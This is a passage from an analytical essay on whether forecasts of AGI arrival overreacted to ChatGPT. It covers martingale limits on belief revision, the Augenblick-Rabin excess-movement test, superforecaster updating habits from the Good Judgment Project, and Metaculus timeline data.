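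*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), by Daniel Björkegren, found that bond yields fell around releases of models that companies kept under their own control but rose around releases of models anyone could download. Both kinds of release can reveal faster progress, so investors may have been responding to who would profit from AI as well as how soon it would arrive.

Economists therefore can't yet use bond yields to decide whether forecasters overreacted to ChatGPT. Under the simple theory, the fall in yields means that investors saw less reason than AI researchers did to expect transformative AI soon, but under Maresca's later model it could mean that investors were expecting it sooner.

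## When is a run of revisions in one direction a sign of error?

A run of revisions in one direction is a sign of error only if the forecaster could have foreseen, on average, where the revisions would take her forecast. She may revise upwards five times in a row, and even expect to, without making a mistake. Surveys and market prices don't show what the right forecast was in 2023, so critics often judge the path of the forecasts instead. Repeated revisions in one direction can show that forecasters are reacting too slowly when they are estimating the probability of a fixed event, such as AGI before 2030, but this inference mostly fails for the median dates that people usually quote, which moved earlier through 2022 and again in 2023.

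### How far a probability can rise

The martingale property limits how likely a large rise can be, because a coherent forecaster's later probabilities must average out to her present one. Suppose she gives AGI before 2030 a 5% chance, and let *q* be the chance that her probability ever reaches 50%. If she stopped revising as soon as it did, her final probability would still have to average 5%, because choosing when to stop can't create a tendency to rise or fall. The cases in which she reaches 50% add at least *q* × 50% to that average, and the other cases can't add less than zero. So *q* × 50% is at most 5%, and *q* is at most 10%.

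The same steps work for any starting point. A probability has at most a 1/*k* chance of ever growing *k*-fold. The mathematician Jean Ville proved the general result in 1939, and it appears in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) as

P(*Z* ever reaches *u*) ≤ *Z*₀ / *u*

Here *Z* is any quantity that never goes below zero and doesn't rise on average, and *Z*₀ is its starting value. Ville called this result the theorem of gamblers' ruin, according to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022). A gambler who starts with one coin and plays only fair games has at most a 1-in-1,000 chance of ever winning a casino's thousand coins.

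The limit is often close to the true chance. By the start of 2030 the forecaster will know whether AGI has arrived, so her probability must end at 0% or 100%. If it changes only in small steps, the chance that it reaches 50% is almost exactly 10%. AGI then arrives in half of those cases, which accounts for all of her original 5%. If her probability can jump straight past 50%, the chance is lower.

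When the probability of an event falls, the probability that it won't happen rises, so the limit applies to falls too. Someone who is 95% sure of AGI before 2030 has at most a 10% chance of ever dropping to 50%. But someone at 20% can have up to an 89% chance of ever dropping to 10%, because the opposite probability only has to rise from 80% to 90%. For low probabilities, the limit is therefore much higher on the chance of halving than on the chance of doubling.

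The individual revisions made around the time of ChatGPT's release are well within these limits and too small to suggest a mistake. Cotra's probability of transformative AI by 2036 rose from 15% to 35%, and in 2020 she could coherently have given up to a 43% chance that it would rise that far. Samotsvety's probability of AGI by about 2042 rose from 32% to roughly 50%, and the group could coherently have given that rise a chance of up to 64%.

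Critics also tend to quote the most dramatic revisions. If fifty people each give 5% to a different, unrelated event, as many as five of them may reach 50% at some point without anyone having erred. Forecasters of AGI are harder to judge because they all follow the same news. If fifty of them start at 5%, most likely either hardly any will reach 50% or most will, and if most do, their revisions aren't separate surprises.

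### Alarm at releases people expected

Joe Carlsmith's essay *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) applies these limits to people who become more alarmed each time a company releases a better model. A release may justify the alarm if it surprised them. But many expected AI to keep improving, and if they can foresee that the next model will frighten them, they should already be more worried. Carlsmith writes about the risk of catastrophe, but the argument applies equally to timelines.

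He blames a gap between explicit belief and gut feeling. For years he accepted the arguments about advanced AI intellectually, but they didn't feel real. He compares this with soldiers who would have said before a war that the trenches would be unpleasant, yet were unprepared for them. In April 2023 he read about an experiment in which researchers put 25 AI characters in a small simulated town, where they organised a Valentine's Day party. He felt more inclined to believe that he was living in a simulation himself, even though a friend had told him months earlier that such simulated worlds were coming and he hadn't doubted it.

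Carlsmith found the same gap in his own published forecast. In 2021 he put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that the relevant kind of advanced AI would exist by then at 65%. Together, these figures imply a risk of about 8% if such systems were built. But when he imagined facing machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more frightened than that. He soon more than doubled his estimate.

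Incoherence of this kind can cost money. The man in his GPT-6 example expected a "scary smart" model to raise his estimate of the risk to 20%, when it would really raise it to 50%. Suppose he agrees now to sell a ticket for $30 if GPT-6 turns out that way, and the ticket pays $100 in a catastrophe. He values it at $20 and expects to gain $10. When GPT-6 appears, he values the ticket at $50 and still has to sell it for $30. (Collecting the $100 would be difficult, of course.)

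This argument assumes that the later reaction is the better one. Someone with a fear of flying knows that she will think a crash more likely once she is on board, but she shouldn't raise her estimate in advance. Carlsmith accepts that deciding when to trust the later reaction is a matter of judgment. He generally trusts his future self, who will have more evidence, and he would also do so if the later reaction were calmer.

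The fear of flying is a closer comparison for timelines than he suggests. Trying a chatbot shows a person vividly that a machine can hold a conversation, but not how soon machines will be able to do most jobs. A forecaster who expects a demonstration to impress her should ask whether it will teach her anything about timelines before she moves her forecast in advance.

### Movement that a forecaster can rightly expect

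A coherent forecaster usually expects her probability to move towards the outcome she already thinks more likely. If she gives AGI before 2030 a 10% chance, she should normally expect that figure to fall as years pass without AGI. Carlsmith therefore treats repeated rises in a low probability as a warning sign, but he describes exceptions, which he credits to Katja Grace, who led the surveys of AI researchers.

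In one example, a passenger on a boat heading down a river thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is none, a sign after one mile will say so. Any waterfall has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill her, so her risk of death is 8%. She is 80% confident that she will pass the first mile without seeing a sign, which would raise her estimate to 10%. She can therefore predict that her estimate will probably rise, even though she thinks she probably won't die. But if it jumps to 50% at that point, the increase is larger than the missing sign justifies.

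A timeline forecast can behave the same way over a much longer run. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI can arrive before 2030 only if each of the next five generations of AI models keeps up the current pace. She gives each generation an 80% chance of doing so if the previous ones did. If all five succeed, she gives AGI a 61% chance of arriving before 2030, so her forecast today is 20%.

| Generations that kept up the pace | Her chance of AGI before 2030 | Chance of getting this far |
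|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 100% |
| 1 | 25% | 80% |
| 2 | 31% | 64% |
| 3 | 39% | 51% |
| 4 | 49% | 41% |
| 5 | 61% | 33% |

Before each release, the forecaster is 80% sure that she will revise upwards. Her revisions are coherent because she would drop her probability to zero if a generation failed. She has a 33% chance of making five upward revisions in a row and tripling her probability, which is as high as the 1/*k* limit allows. A critic who looks back after five successes sees that she kept raising her probability, but not how far she would have lowered it after a failure.

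The same forecaster would be making a mistake if the first success took her to 40%. She had given that success an 80% chance, so moving to 40% means she should have started at 32%, not 20%. The error is in the size of the revision, so its direction alone doesn't show it. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* repeats the common view that Bayesians shouldn't be able to predict which direction they will update. Under that view, every revision she makes would count as an error, even when its size is right.

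Before a release, a forecaster can check herself by writing down what she will forecast if the model is as good as she expects and what she will forecast if it isn't. If the average of the two, weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is, differs from her current forecast, at least one of these numbers is wrong. Few people left such records in 2022, so it is hard to tell which revisions after ChatGPT were mistakes of this kind.

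Carlsmith warns against applying the rules too strictly to people, who don't have a complete set of expectations about their own future opinions. His own worry varies from day to day without any news. Grace suggested to him that people can keep only part of the evidence in mind at once, so different considerations dominate at different times. Economists have a way to measure whether someone's opinion swings too much.

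### A test for changing one's mind too much

Augenblick and Rabin compare the movement in a person's probability of an event with the reduction in her uncertainty about it. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in her probability, so a rise from 20% to 30% adds 0.1², or 0.01. Her uncertainty at any moment is *π*(1 − *π*), where *π* is her probability at that moment. It is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. The uncertainty reduction is her initial uncertainty minus her final uncertainty, which is negative if she ends up less certain.

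For a coherent forecaster, movement and uncertainty reduction are equal on average, whatever evidence she sees. In a simple example, a person watches two tosses of a fair coin and reports her probability that both will be heads, starting at 25%.

| Tosses | Her probability | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25%, 50%, 100% | 0.3125 |
| Heads, tails | 25%, 50%, 0% | 0.3125 |
| Tails, heads | 25%, 0%, 0% | 0.0625 |
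| Tails, tails | 25%, 0%, 0% | 0.0625 |

The four cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 0.1875. Her uncertainty starts at 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875 and always ends at zero, so it falls by 0.1875 in every case. The movement equals that fall only on average, not in any of the four cases.

To see why this holds in general, take one revision from *π* to *π*′. Movement minus uncertainty reduction is

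(*π*′ − *π*)² − [*π*(1 − *π*) − *π*′(1 − *π*′)] = (2*π* − 1)(*π* − *π*′)

The factor 2*π* − 1 is fixed before the news arrives. The other factor, *π* − *π*′, averages zero by the martingale property, so the product averages zero too, as does the sum of these products over any number of revisions. The changes have to be squared because the absolute sizes of a coherent person's many tiny revisions can add up to almost any total.

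Excess movement is the difference between the two sides. Augenblick and Rabin worked out how four common errors affect it in simple models of updating.

| Error | Movement | Certainty gained | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little weight on the starting probability | too much | too little | positive |
| Too much weight on the starting probability | too little | too much | negative |
| Too much weight on the news | too much | too much | positive |
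| Too little weight on the news | too little | too little | negative |

When a forecaster sees a long series of signals, the first two rows hold only if the error is large enough. A critic who knows nothing about the evidence can observe only the last column, so she can't tell whether a forecaster neglects the starting probability or overrates the news. Both errors count as overreaction in this field, and forecasts in a large tournament showed moderate excess movement of this kind when tested.

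### Applying the test to a timeline forecast

Suppose someone who follows AI news closely and reacts to it changes their probability of AGI before 2030 from 10% to 25%, then to 40%, back to 25%, and up to 45%.

| Revision | Movement | Uncertainty reduction | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 25% | 0.0225 | −0.0975 | 0.12 |
| 25% to 40% | 0.0225 | −0.0525 | 0.075 |
| 40% to 25% | 0.0225 | 0.0525 | −0.03 |
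| 25% to 45% | 0.04 | −0.06 | 0.10 |
| Total | 0.1075 | −0.1575 | 0.265 |

The forecaster revised her estimate four times, and her uncertainty rose from 0.09 to 0.2475. This record alone doesn't prove that she was reacting without learning, though it looks that way. A forecaster with coherent beliefs who starts at 10% can have up to a 22% chance of reaching 45%, and anyone who does will be less certain at 45% than at 10%.

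Augenblick and Rabin calculated how much movement a single record must show before we can reject the hypothesis that the forecaster is coherent. Over the whole life of a question, a coherent forecaster who starts at 10% should average 0.09 of movement and has less than a 5% chance of exceeding 1.64. The invented forecaster has accumulated 0.1075 so far. When the question closes, her last revision to 0% or 100% will bring her total to 0.31 or 0.41. Both totals are several times the average but far below the 1.64 needed to reject coherence.

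For someone who starts at 50%, the same method gives a cutoff of 2.69. She could swing between 20% and 80% seven times before exceeding it on the eighth. The true cutoff is probably about half that, since Augenblick and Rabin's numerical work suggests 1.31, but even the lower figure allows a lot of movement back and forth.

Pooling many records makes the test much more powerful. As a rule of thumb, Augenblick and Rabin recommend at least 3 units of total movement, which would take about 28 records like the invented one. The records also need to be independent. Twenty-eight people's forecasts of AGI before 2030 wouldn't be, because the same releases would have moved most of them. A researcher would do better with one person's forecasts on many separate questions.

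### What the test misses

The test is a poor way to judge a steady run of revisions in one direction. Suppose a forecaster underreacts to every piece of good news about AI and so moves from 10% to 50% in steps of ten points. Her movement is only 0.04, but her uncertainty rises by 0.16, so her excess movement is 0.20, which looks like overreaction. If she continues from 50% to 90% in the same way, her excess movement over that stretch is −0.12, which looks like underreaction. Her behaviour is the same throughout, and the sign changes only because her uncertainty starts to fall once she passes 50%.

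Underreaction produces negative excess movement only on average across all the ways events could have gone, including those with bad news. AI forecasters have seen only one history, and it contained a lot of good news. Nearly everyone who started with a low probability and paid attention will therefore show positive excess movement, whether they overreacted, underreacted or reacted correctly.

Augenblick and Rabin acknowledge that other tests are better at finding drift towards one answer. One alternative is to check whether upward revisions tend to follow upward revisions, though the result depends on how often the researcher records the forecast. *Martingale Score* (2025) describes another, designed for language models, which compares each revision with the belief before it. If reasoning tends to move a model further towards the answer it already leans towards, the model is confirming its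 opinion instead of learning. These methods also need many questions, because a coherent forecaster will sometimes make a long run of revisions in one direction on any single question.

Random error in the reports causes a different problem. If a forecaster's stated figure is her real belief plus noise with variance *σ*², each revision adds 2*σ*² to her excess movement on average. If the noise has a standard deviation of about five percentage points and she reports monthly for five years, it will add about 0.30, more than the 0.25 of total movement that a coherent person at 50% should expect. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which used the test on AI agents, notes that the same error enters two consecutive revisions with opposite signs. A figure that is too high by chance will seem to rise and then fall back, just as it would in a genuine overreaction.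 Augenblick and Rabin argue that if the person's actual opinion wanders at random, it may be fair to call her incoherent.

A forecaster can also pass the test while being badly informed. Someone who ignored every paper on language models until November 2022, and then reacted correctly to ChatGPT alone, would have coherent beliefs. Her record would look the same as that of someone who had no access to the papers. So the test can't detect the earlier underreaction that may explain many of the large revisions in 2023.

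### Why dates are harder to judge than probabilities

Most public timeline forecasts are dates, and the test doesn't work on dates alone. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any series of expected values, however wild, can be very likely for some coherent person. In their example, a number bounces between 0.01 and 0.99 a hundred times. If the number is a person's probability of an event, she is almost certainly incoherent. But the same bounces could be routine if it is her expected winnings from a gamble in which she could win or lose ten billion, because they are tiny compared with the stakes.

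Unlike a probability, which must stay between 0 and 1, an expected date has no built-in scale. The critic therefore needs to know the forecaster's variance, a measure of how spread out her possible dates are. The equivalent rule for dates is that expected movement, in squared years, equals the expected fall in variance.

Suppose two forecasters publish identical series, in which the expected date for HLMI moves 13 years earlier. That revision is 169 squared years of movement. The first forecaster started with a standard deviation of 20 years, or a variance of 400. She should expect 400 squared years of movement on average over the life of her forecast, so this revision is unremarkable. The second started with a standard deviation of 5 years, or a variance of 25, so she should have seen at most a 15% chance of ever moving that much.

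Real forecasters seem to be closer to the first case. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that a wide range of dates is the right response to lasting disagreement among experts, and notes that many of those experts have wide ranges too. A forecaster's range can also widen as she learns. Modellers at the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, told a reader that another year of data should, on average, reduce their uncertainty about when AI will automate coding. But if the data pointed to later dates, their uncertainty might grow, because they expect computing power and research staff to increase more slowly in later years, which would spread the probabilities over a longer period.

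Medians are worse than expected dates for detecting error because they don't have the martingale property at all. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has a 60% chance of arriving in 2035 and a 40% chance of arriving in 2075, and she will find out which tomorrow. Her median today is 2035. It has a 40% chance of moving 40 years later tomorrow and will otherwise stay the same, so on average it will move 16 years later. She can predict this average shift today even though there is no error in her forecast.

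A median can also jump when beliefs hardly change. If a forecaster puts 51% on 2035 and 49% on 2075, moving two percentage points from the earlier date to the later one shifts her median by 40 years. The researchers' forecast for full automation of labor is somewhat prone to such jumps, because the respondents are split into two camps.

Medians remain popular partly because they are what people recorded. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reconstructs the views of two of the group's forecasters back to 2018. It uses their median dates for AGI because they had the most past data for that measure. Medians can show that a forecaster changed her mind, but judging whether she changed it too much requires her probability for a fixed year at each point, or at least the spread around each median.

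### The receding median

A forecaster's median date for AGI moves later as time passes, even if she learns nothing except that AGI hasn't arrived yet. Suppose she thinks AGI has a constant 2% chance of arriving each year. Her median wait is 34 years, so in 2022 her median date is 2056. If AGI hasn't arrived by 2026, her median wait is still 34 years, so her median date has moved to 2060, one year later for each year that passed.

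Keeping the same date therefore shortens the forecast wait. If she still says 2056 in 2026, her wait has fallen to 30 years and the yearly chance she implies has risen to 2.3%. The same happened with the researchers' median date for HLMI, which changed by only one year between 2016 and 2022 while the median wait fell from about 45 years to about 37. If the researchers had a constant yearly chance in mind each time, it rose from about 1.5% to 1.9%, so they had become somewhat more optimistic about progress before ChatGPT.

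A forecaster who doesn't know the yearly chance of AGI should move her date later even faster. Tom Davidson's report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy treats each year of AI research as one attempt at AGI, with an unknown but constant chance of success. As Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains, the forecaster chooses a probability for the first attempt and a setting that controls how quickly failures lower it. Suppose she starts in 2020 with a 1-in-50 chance for the first year and a setting that lowers it to 1 in 51 after one failure, 1 in 52 after two, and so on. Her median wait starts at 49 years and grows by a year with every failure. By 2030, after ten failures, it is 59 years, so her median date has moved from 2069 to 2089, two years for each year that passed.

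If a forecaster expects the yearly chance of AGI to rise as technology improves, her median date will move later by less than a year for each year that passes without AGI. For any forecast, if AGI hasn't arrived and she has learned nothing else, her new median should be the date at a higher percentile of her original forecast. That percentile is 50% plus half the probability she originally gave to AGI arriving by now. For example, if in 2022 she gave a 10% chance to AGI by 2026, her median in 2026 should be the date at her original 55th percentile.

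Most discussions of changing timelines omit this benchmark. In the replies to *Has anyone increased their AGI timelines?*, one commenter says that in 2015 he expected AGI in about ten years and that his median later became 2030. Extending the pattern, he guesses that he will say 2032.5 in 2029 and 2033.75 in 2032. The wait shrinks from 10 years in 2015 to 3.5 years in 2029 and less than 2 years in 2032, so each of those forecasts puts AGI closer than the one before, even though the later dates make him appear to keep losing confidence.

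The benchmark makes little difference to the measured response to ChatGPT, because the surveys before and after its release were only about a year apart. With a constant yearly chance of HLMI, the researchers' median date should have moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to about 2061 in the 2023 survey. It moved to 2047, so the news shifted it by about 14 years, rather than the unadjusted difference of 13. The correction becomes important over longer periods, because a forecaster whose date has slipped by three years since 2022 may have learned nothing discouraging about AI.

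### A crowd is not one forecaster

The limits on belief apply to a single person, but the longest records of AI forecasts come from crowds whose members change. Suppose a hundred people give AGI before 2030 a 20% chance, and after an exciting release a hundred newcomers join who give it 40%. The average rises to 30%. When the newcomers lose interest and the site stops counting their forecasts, it falls back to 20%. The record looks like an overreaction followed by a reversal, although none of the two hundred changed their mind.

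The average forecast of a crowd with fixed membership can also rise repeatedly without any member making an error. Suppose everyone starts at 20%, and a new result on language models justifies 40%. Half of the crowd reads about it at once and the other half a year later. The average goes from 20% to 30% and then to 40%. Anyone who knows how slowly research news travels can predict the second rise, so the average violates the martingale property. But each person revised once, by the right amount, as soon as they saw the evidence.

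Something like this probably happened with AI, since the surveyed researchers seem to have revised their forecasts later than Metaculus forecasters did. Together the two series look like one long, predictable shift towards earlier dates, but they could equally show two groups reacting once each.

Betting-market prices behave more like one person's beliefs, because a trader who can predict the next change can profit from it, and her trades remove the pattern. Augenblick and Rabin found that movement and uncertainty reduction were nearly equal on average in a large sports-betting market, after filtering out the very fast changes caused by trading itself. Nobody earns money this way by correcting a Metaculus median or a survey average, so predictable runs can last.

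The remedy is to follow individuals, as *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* does by including only people who made at least two forecasts with similar definitions of AGI. However, it records dates with rough ranges, which the writer often had to guess, and rounds the time of each forecast to one of four points. It can show which way each person moved, but a test for excess movement would need the same people to repeatedly state their probability of AGI by one fixed year, under one definition.

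## How do accurate forecasters update?

The most accurate forecasters in a four-year tournament on world politics revised their forecasts often and by small amounts. Their revisions could be small mainly because their first estimates were good, so a forecaster won't become more accurate just by making smaller revisions. Tournament forecasters in general seem to have changed their probabilities too much along the way while still ending up slightly too close to their first forecasts.

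### The Good Judgment Project

The Good Judgment Project beat four other university groups to win the 2011–2015 forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, to find better ways of predicting world events. In *Forecasting Tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) attribute the project's lead over the simple average of the crowd's forecasts to training, well-motivated teams and prediction markets, elite teams of the best forecasters, and better algorithms for combining forecasts.

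Each of the four seasons lasted nine or ten months and had over 100 questions, many about whether something would happen by a set date. Forecasters chose which questions to answer and could change their probabilities until a question closed. The project graded them with the Brier score, where lower is better. On a yes-or-no question, this is twice the square of the gap between 100% and the probability a forecaster gave to the right answer, so a probability of 80% scores 0.08, 50% scores 0.5, and 20% scores 1.28. The project averaged the scores over every day after a person's first forecast, which penalised anyone who left an outdated probability in place.

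Participants received gift certificates regardless of accuracy, but a leaderboard listed the best fifty in each group. The top 2% each season became superforecasters and joined small teams with one another. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, examined 150,000 forecasts by 743 people on 199 events and found that skill was consistent over time, so the superforecasters' success wasn't just luck.

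The project gave about half of its forecasters, chosen at random, an hour of training in how to start from base rates (how often similar events had happened before), combine several sources, and revise in response to news. Trained forecasters scored about 8% to 10% better. However, *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting* reanalysed the first two years with a different statistical model and found that, after controlling for other variables, the effects of training and teamwork shrank, mostly disappeared or in some cases reversed.

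### Small steps and frequent steps

Atanasov and colleagues studied 515 of the project's forecasters, all working alone, on 481 questions. They measured each person's updating habits on a random half of the questions and accuracy on the other half, so that a lucky run on a few questions couldn't create a link between habits and accuracy. They then split the forecasters at the median number of forecasts per question (1.6) and the median revision size (19 percentage points).

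| Updating habits | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Small, frequent revisions | 0.29 |
| Large, frequent revisions | 0.37 |
| Small, infrequent revisions | 0.39 |
| Large, infrequent revisions | 0.43 |

The average person in this sample made 2.0 forecasts per question, an initial estimate and one revision, and changed the probability by 20 percentage points at a time. The 175 superforecasters averaged 5.1 forecasts per question and changed them by 11 points at a time. Part of that difference may come from the training and teammates that all the superforecasters had.

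Small updates and frequent updates were both associated with accuracy, but for different reasons. Atanasov and colleagues scored each person's first and last forecasts separately, adjusting the scores for question difficulty. The table shows how much better forecasters did when the size or frequency of their updates was one standard deviation from the average.

| Habit | First forecast | Last forecast |
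|---|---|---|
| Smaller revisions | 0.12 better | 0.04 better |
| More frequent revisions | no difference | 0.18 better |

People who changed their forecasts in small steps were more accurate from the start, so they had less to correct. They scored higher than others on tests of abstract reasoning but didn't read more news. People who revised often were no more accurate than others at first but became so later. They logged in more often, clicked on more news links and knew more about politics.

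Small revisions are mostly a sign of a good first estimate. Atanasov and colleagues warn against making them a rule. To test the effect of revision size, they recalculated everyone's last forecasts with each revision made smaller or larger. Shrinking the revisions worsened scores by up to 4%, while enlarging them by 20% to 30% improved scores by only 0.3%. About 65% of forecasters would have gained from larger revisions and 25% from smaller ones, so on average they underreacted slightly.

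### Forecasters who changed their minds too much

Augenblick and Rabin reached a seemingly opposite conclusion from the same tournament. They applied their movement test to 3,408 forecasters and 291 events from 2011 to 2014. On average, the forecasters' probabilities moved 20% more than the fall in their uncertainty could justify, and 64% of the forecasters moved theirs too much.

Careless reporting is unlikely to explain the excess movement. For random error alone to produce it, the figures reported by someone who believed 50% would have had to vary around her real belief with a standard deviation of about 13 points. Among people who made many forecasts, those who moved too much in the first half of a year also usually did so in the second half, with a correlation of 0.71.

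Betting markets came much closer to the standard. Augenblick and Rabin examined 7.4 million prices from about 286,000 sports contests on Betfair, a British betting exchange. The probabilities implied by these prices moved 4.6% too much, or 1.2% too much when the smallest trades were excluded. Combining many people's opinions may cancel out some of their individual swings, making the crowd's forecast steadier than its members' forecasts.

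Atanasov and colleagues ran a version of the movement test on their own sample. Forecasters who made small updates had almost no excess movement, while those who made large updates had by far the most.

### How both errors can occur together

The two results are compatible because the tests measure different things. Atanasov and colleagues enlarged every revision by 30%, which moved the last forecast 30% further from the first (unless it hit 0% or 100%), regardless of the path between them. The movement test counts every step. A forecaster who goes from 50% to 80%, back to 50% and then to 70% has moved a lot in total, but if the evidence by then justifies 80%, her last forecast is still too close to 50%.

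In *Base-Rate Neglect*, Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin (2019) model a person who gives too little weight to her earlier beliefs whenever news arrives. This one error makes her overreact to the latest news. It also makes her beliefs too moderate on average, because she has partly discarded the evidence behind her earlier ones.

Suppose each piece of good news about an event should triple its odds, and each piece of bad news should cut them to a third. A forecaster starts at 50%. Before she takes in each new item, she halves the weight of everything she learned earlier by taking the square root of her current odds.

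| News so far | Correct probability | Her probability |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 75% | 75% |
| Good, good | 90% | 84% |
| Good, good, good | 96% | 87% |
| Good, good, good, bad | 90% | 47% |

After three good items she is too cautious, and then one bad item lowers her forecast by 40 points when it should lower it by 6. If she sees only two items before learning the outcome, her movement is 13% too high, averaged across all the ways the news could turn out. But her last forecast would score best if it were about 8% further from her starting point, so she overreacts to news and still doesn't move far enough.

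A bad first estimate can also produce too much movement. Someone who starts at 90% when the evidence supports 70%, and then revises only to 80%, will show too much movement on average because she started out overconfident, even though a larger revision would make her forecast better.

*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) offers a more general way to separate such errors. Bias is a consistent tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low. Information is the variation in a forecaster's probabilities that correlates with the outcome, and noise is the variation that doesn't. In one of the paper's examples, a forecaster predicts whether two coin tosses will both land heads. If she learns the result of the first toss, she should move from 25% to either 50% or 0%. If she makes the same move after hearing about an unrelated toss, her probabilities vary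 just as much, but all of the variation is noise.

Satopää and colleagues applied this model to the tournament and found that training, teamwork and selecting top forecasters all improved accuracy mainly by reducing noise. Even training meant to correct biases worked mostly by reducing noise. Noise may also explain why larger revisions would have helped so little in the simulation, since enlarging a revision also enlarges any random error in it.

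### Movement and accuracy on Metaculus

Metaculus has more questions about AI than the tournament did, and its questions can stay open for years. Grilo (2023), in *Exploring Metaculus’ community predictions*, measured how much the site's combined forecasts moved during the second half of each question's life. Across 1,374 resolved questions, forecasts that moved more tended to be less accurate, with a correlation of 0.26 between movement and Brier score. The correlation was similar, at 0.28, for 33 questions about AI, but with so few questions it could be chance.

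This doesn't mean that updating made the forecasts worse. Commenters on Grilo's analysis pointed out that surprising news both moves forecasts and makes a question hard to predict. A forecaster who responds perfectly to a surprise will still score poorly for the days before it.

Movement exceeded the fall in uncertainty by about 25% across all 5,335 questions in the data and by about 50% across the 199 on AI. Grilo could not rule out that the forecasts were coherent. This is weak evidence that they were, because the analysis tested each question separately and the average question had only 0.02 units of movement, while Augenblick and Rabin recommend at least 3 in total. The excess movement is also hard to interpret because the data include questions about quantities and dates. For these, a forecast's position between the highest and lowest allowed answers doesn't show how uncertain the forecasters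 were.

### From 81 days to several decades

Half of the questions that Atanasov and colleagues studied lasted 81 days or less, so forecasters soon saw their scores and could adjust their habits. Someone who forecasts HLMI for 2047 gets no such feedback. Metaculus can't yet provide it for long-range forecasts either. When Grilo collected the data in March 2023, the site had only eight resolved questions with forecasts made five years in advance, and only one resolved question in its AI category with forecasts made three years in advance.

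Even after HLMI arrives, researchers may not be able to tell whether a forecaster's error came from bias or noise. Satopää and colleagues say it is arguably impossible to separate the two for a single event.

Most tournament questions asked whether something would happen by a deadline, and it usually didn't. Forecasters could therefore become more accurate just by lowering their probabilities a little each week as the deadline approached, even without any news. But the passage of a few months alone should hardly change a forecast of HLMI by 2047.

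The tournament gives some sense of scale, and by its standard the revisions around ChatGPT's release were ordinary in size. In the earlier two-scenario model, a 13-year shift in the median date corresponds to a rise from 20% to 29% in the chance of HLMI within ten years. That 9-point rise is slightly smaller than a superforecaster's average revision. Samotsvety's probability of AGI by about 2042 rose by roughly 18 points, and Cotra's probability of transformative AI by 2036 rose by 20 points, which was the average revision in the main tournament sample.

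The comparison makes them look somewhat better than it should, because a coherent forecaster shouldn't expect more total movement on a question just because it stays open longer. Starting from 15%, Cotra should have expected about 0.13 of movement on average between 2020 and 2036. Her rise to 35% accounted for 0.04, nearly a third, in the first two years. This is fast, but not fast enough to suggest an error, since an unusually informative period would have the same effect.

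### Small steps after a real break

Small updates make sense when news arrives gradually and the first estimate was sound. Atanasov and colleagues warn that their results may not apply where large shifts are much more common, as in clinical drug trials, where data arrive rarely but are very informative. But they doubt that sudden changes would have overturned their findings, because the tournament included questions on the Arab Spring and the Greek financial crisis.

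In the study's own breakdown, small revisions were a good predictor of accuracy on the roughly 73% of questions that depended on timing and ended with no change. On the remaining questions, which included those where something did change, the link was only about a third as strong and could have been due to chance. Frequent revisions predicted accuracy almost as well on these questions as on the others. The comparison is rough because only 165 forecasters had answered enough of the remaining questions, but it suggests that frequent revision is the safer habit to copy when circumstances may be changing.

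Suppose a forecaster gives fast AI progress a 20% chance and then sees evidence that is six times as likely if progress is fast. She should go to 60% at once. If she imitates the superforecasters' average step, she will say 31%, then 42%, then 53%. Her forecasts would be late, and they would also be incoherent, because she would know each time which way she was about to move. The risk is greatest at low probabilities, where a forecaster who never moved more than a point or two might think she was being careful while ignoring strong evidence.

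Someone who had followed language models closely was right to revise only slightly after ChatGPT, because its release wasn't a break from earlier progress. Many machine-learning researchers, however, had barely changed their forecasts between 2016 and 2022. In the tournament, large revisions were mostly a sign of poor first estimates, and smaller revisions would have left those estimates uncorrected. A researcher who moved their HLMI forecast 13 years closer in 2023 may therefore have been right to make such a large correction to a poor earlier forecast.

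## Did forecasts keep moving the same way after 2023?

Most forecasts did not keep moving steadily earlier after 2023. The Metaculus date for AGI stayed near 2031 or 2032, and in spring 2026 a panel of experts gave dates no earlier than AI researchers had given in 2023. A few specialists moved their dates later during 2025 and then much earlier during 2026. Their 2026 revisions followed new evidence that AI was speeding up AI research, so they are only weak evidence that anyone had underreacted to ChatGPT.

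### Drift or fresh news

Testing for drift or reversal is harder with timeline forecasts than with share prices, because AI companies have released important models every few months since 2023. A forecaster who shortened her timeline in 2026 may have been catching up with evidence from 2023 or responding to evidence from 2026.

The difference is whether she could have foreseen the revision, on average. Suppose that in December 2023 she gave AGI by 2035 a 30% chance, then raised it to 50% in 2026 because AI had begun to speed up its own development. If in 2023 she gave that speed-up a 10% chance of happening by 2026, her forecasts are coherent as long as she would have dropped to about 28% without it. If she gave it a 90% chance, she should have started at 45% or more, so she should have made most of her revision in 2023.

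Median forecast dates move later as years pass without AGI, so a slip of a year or two may not be a reversal.

### Metaculus and the expert panel

The median on Metaculus's main AGI question was October 2031 in spring 2023 and 2032 in May 2024. The median would be expected to move later by roughly that much over a year if forecasters had, on balance, learned nothing new. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, gives the Metaculus forecast as a 25% chance by 2027 and 50% by 2031, but doesn't give the date of that forecast.

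In Andrews and Farboodi's study of bond yields, this median moved earlier around the time of 17 of the 30 model releases and later around the time of the other 13. If each move had been equally likely to go either way, at least 17 would have been earlier about 29% of the time. If forecasters had been underreacting to every release, the split should have been more lopsided, though this count ignores how large each move was.

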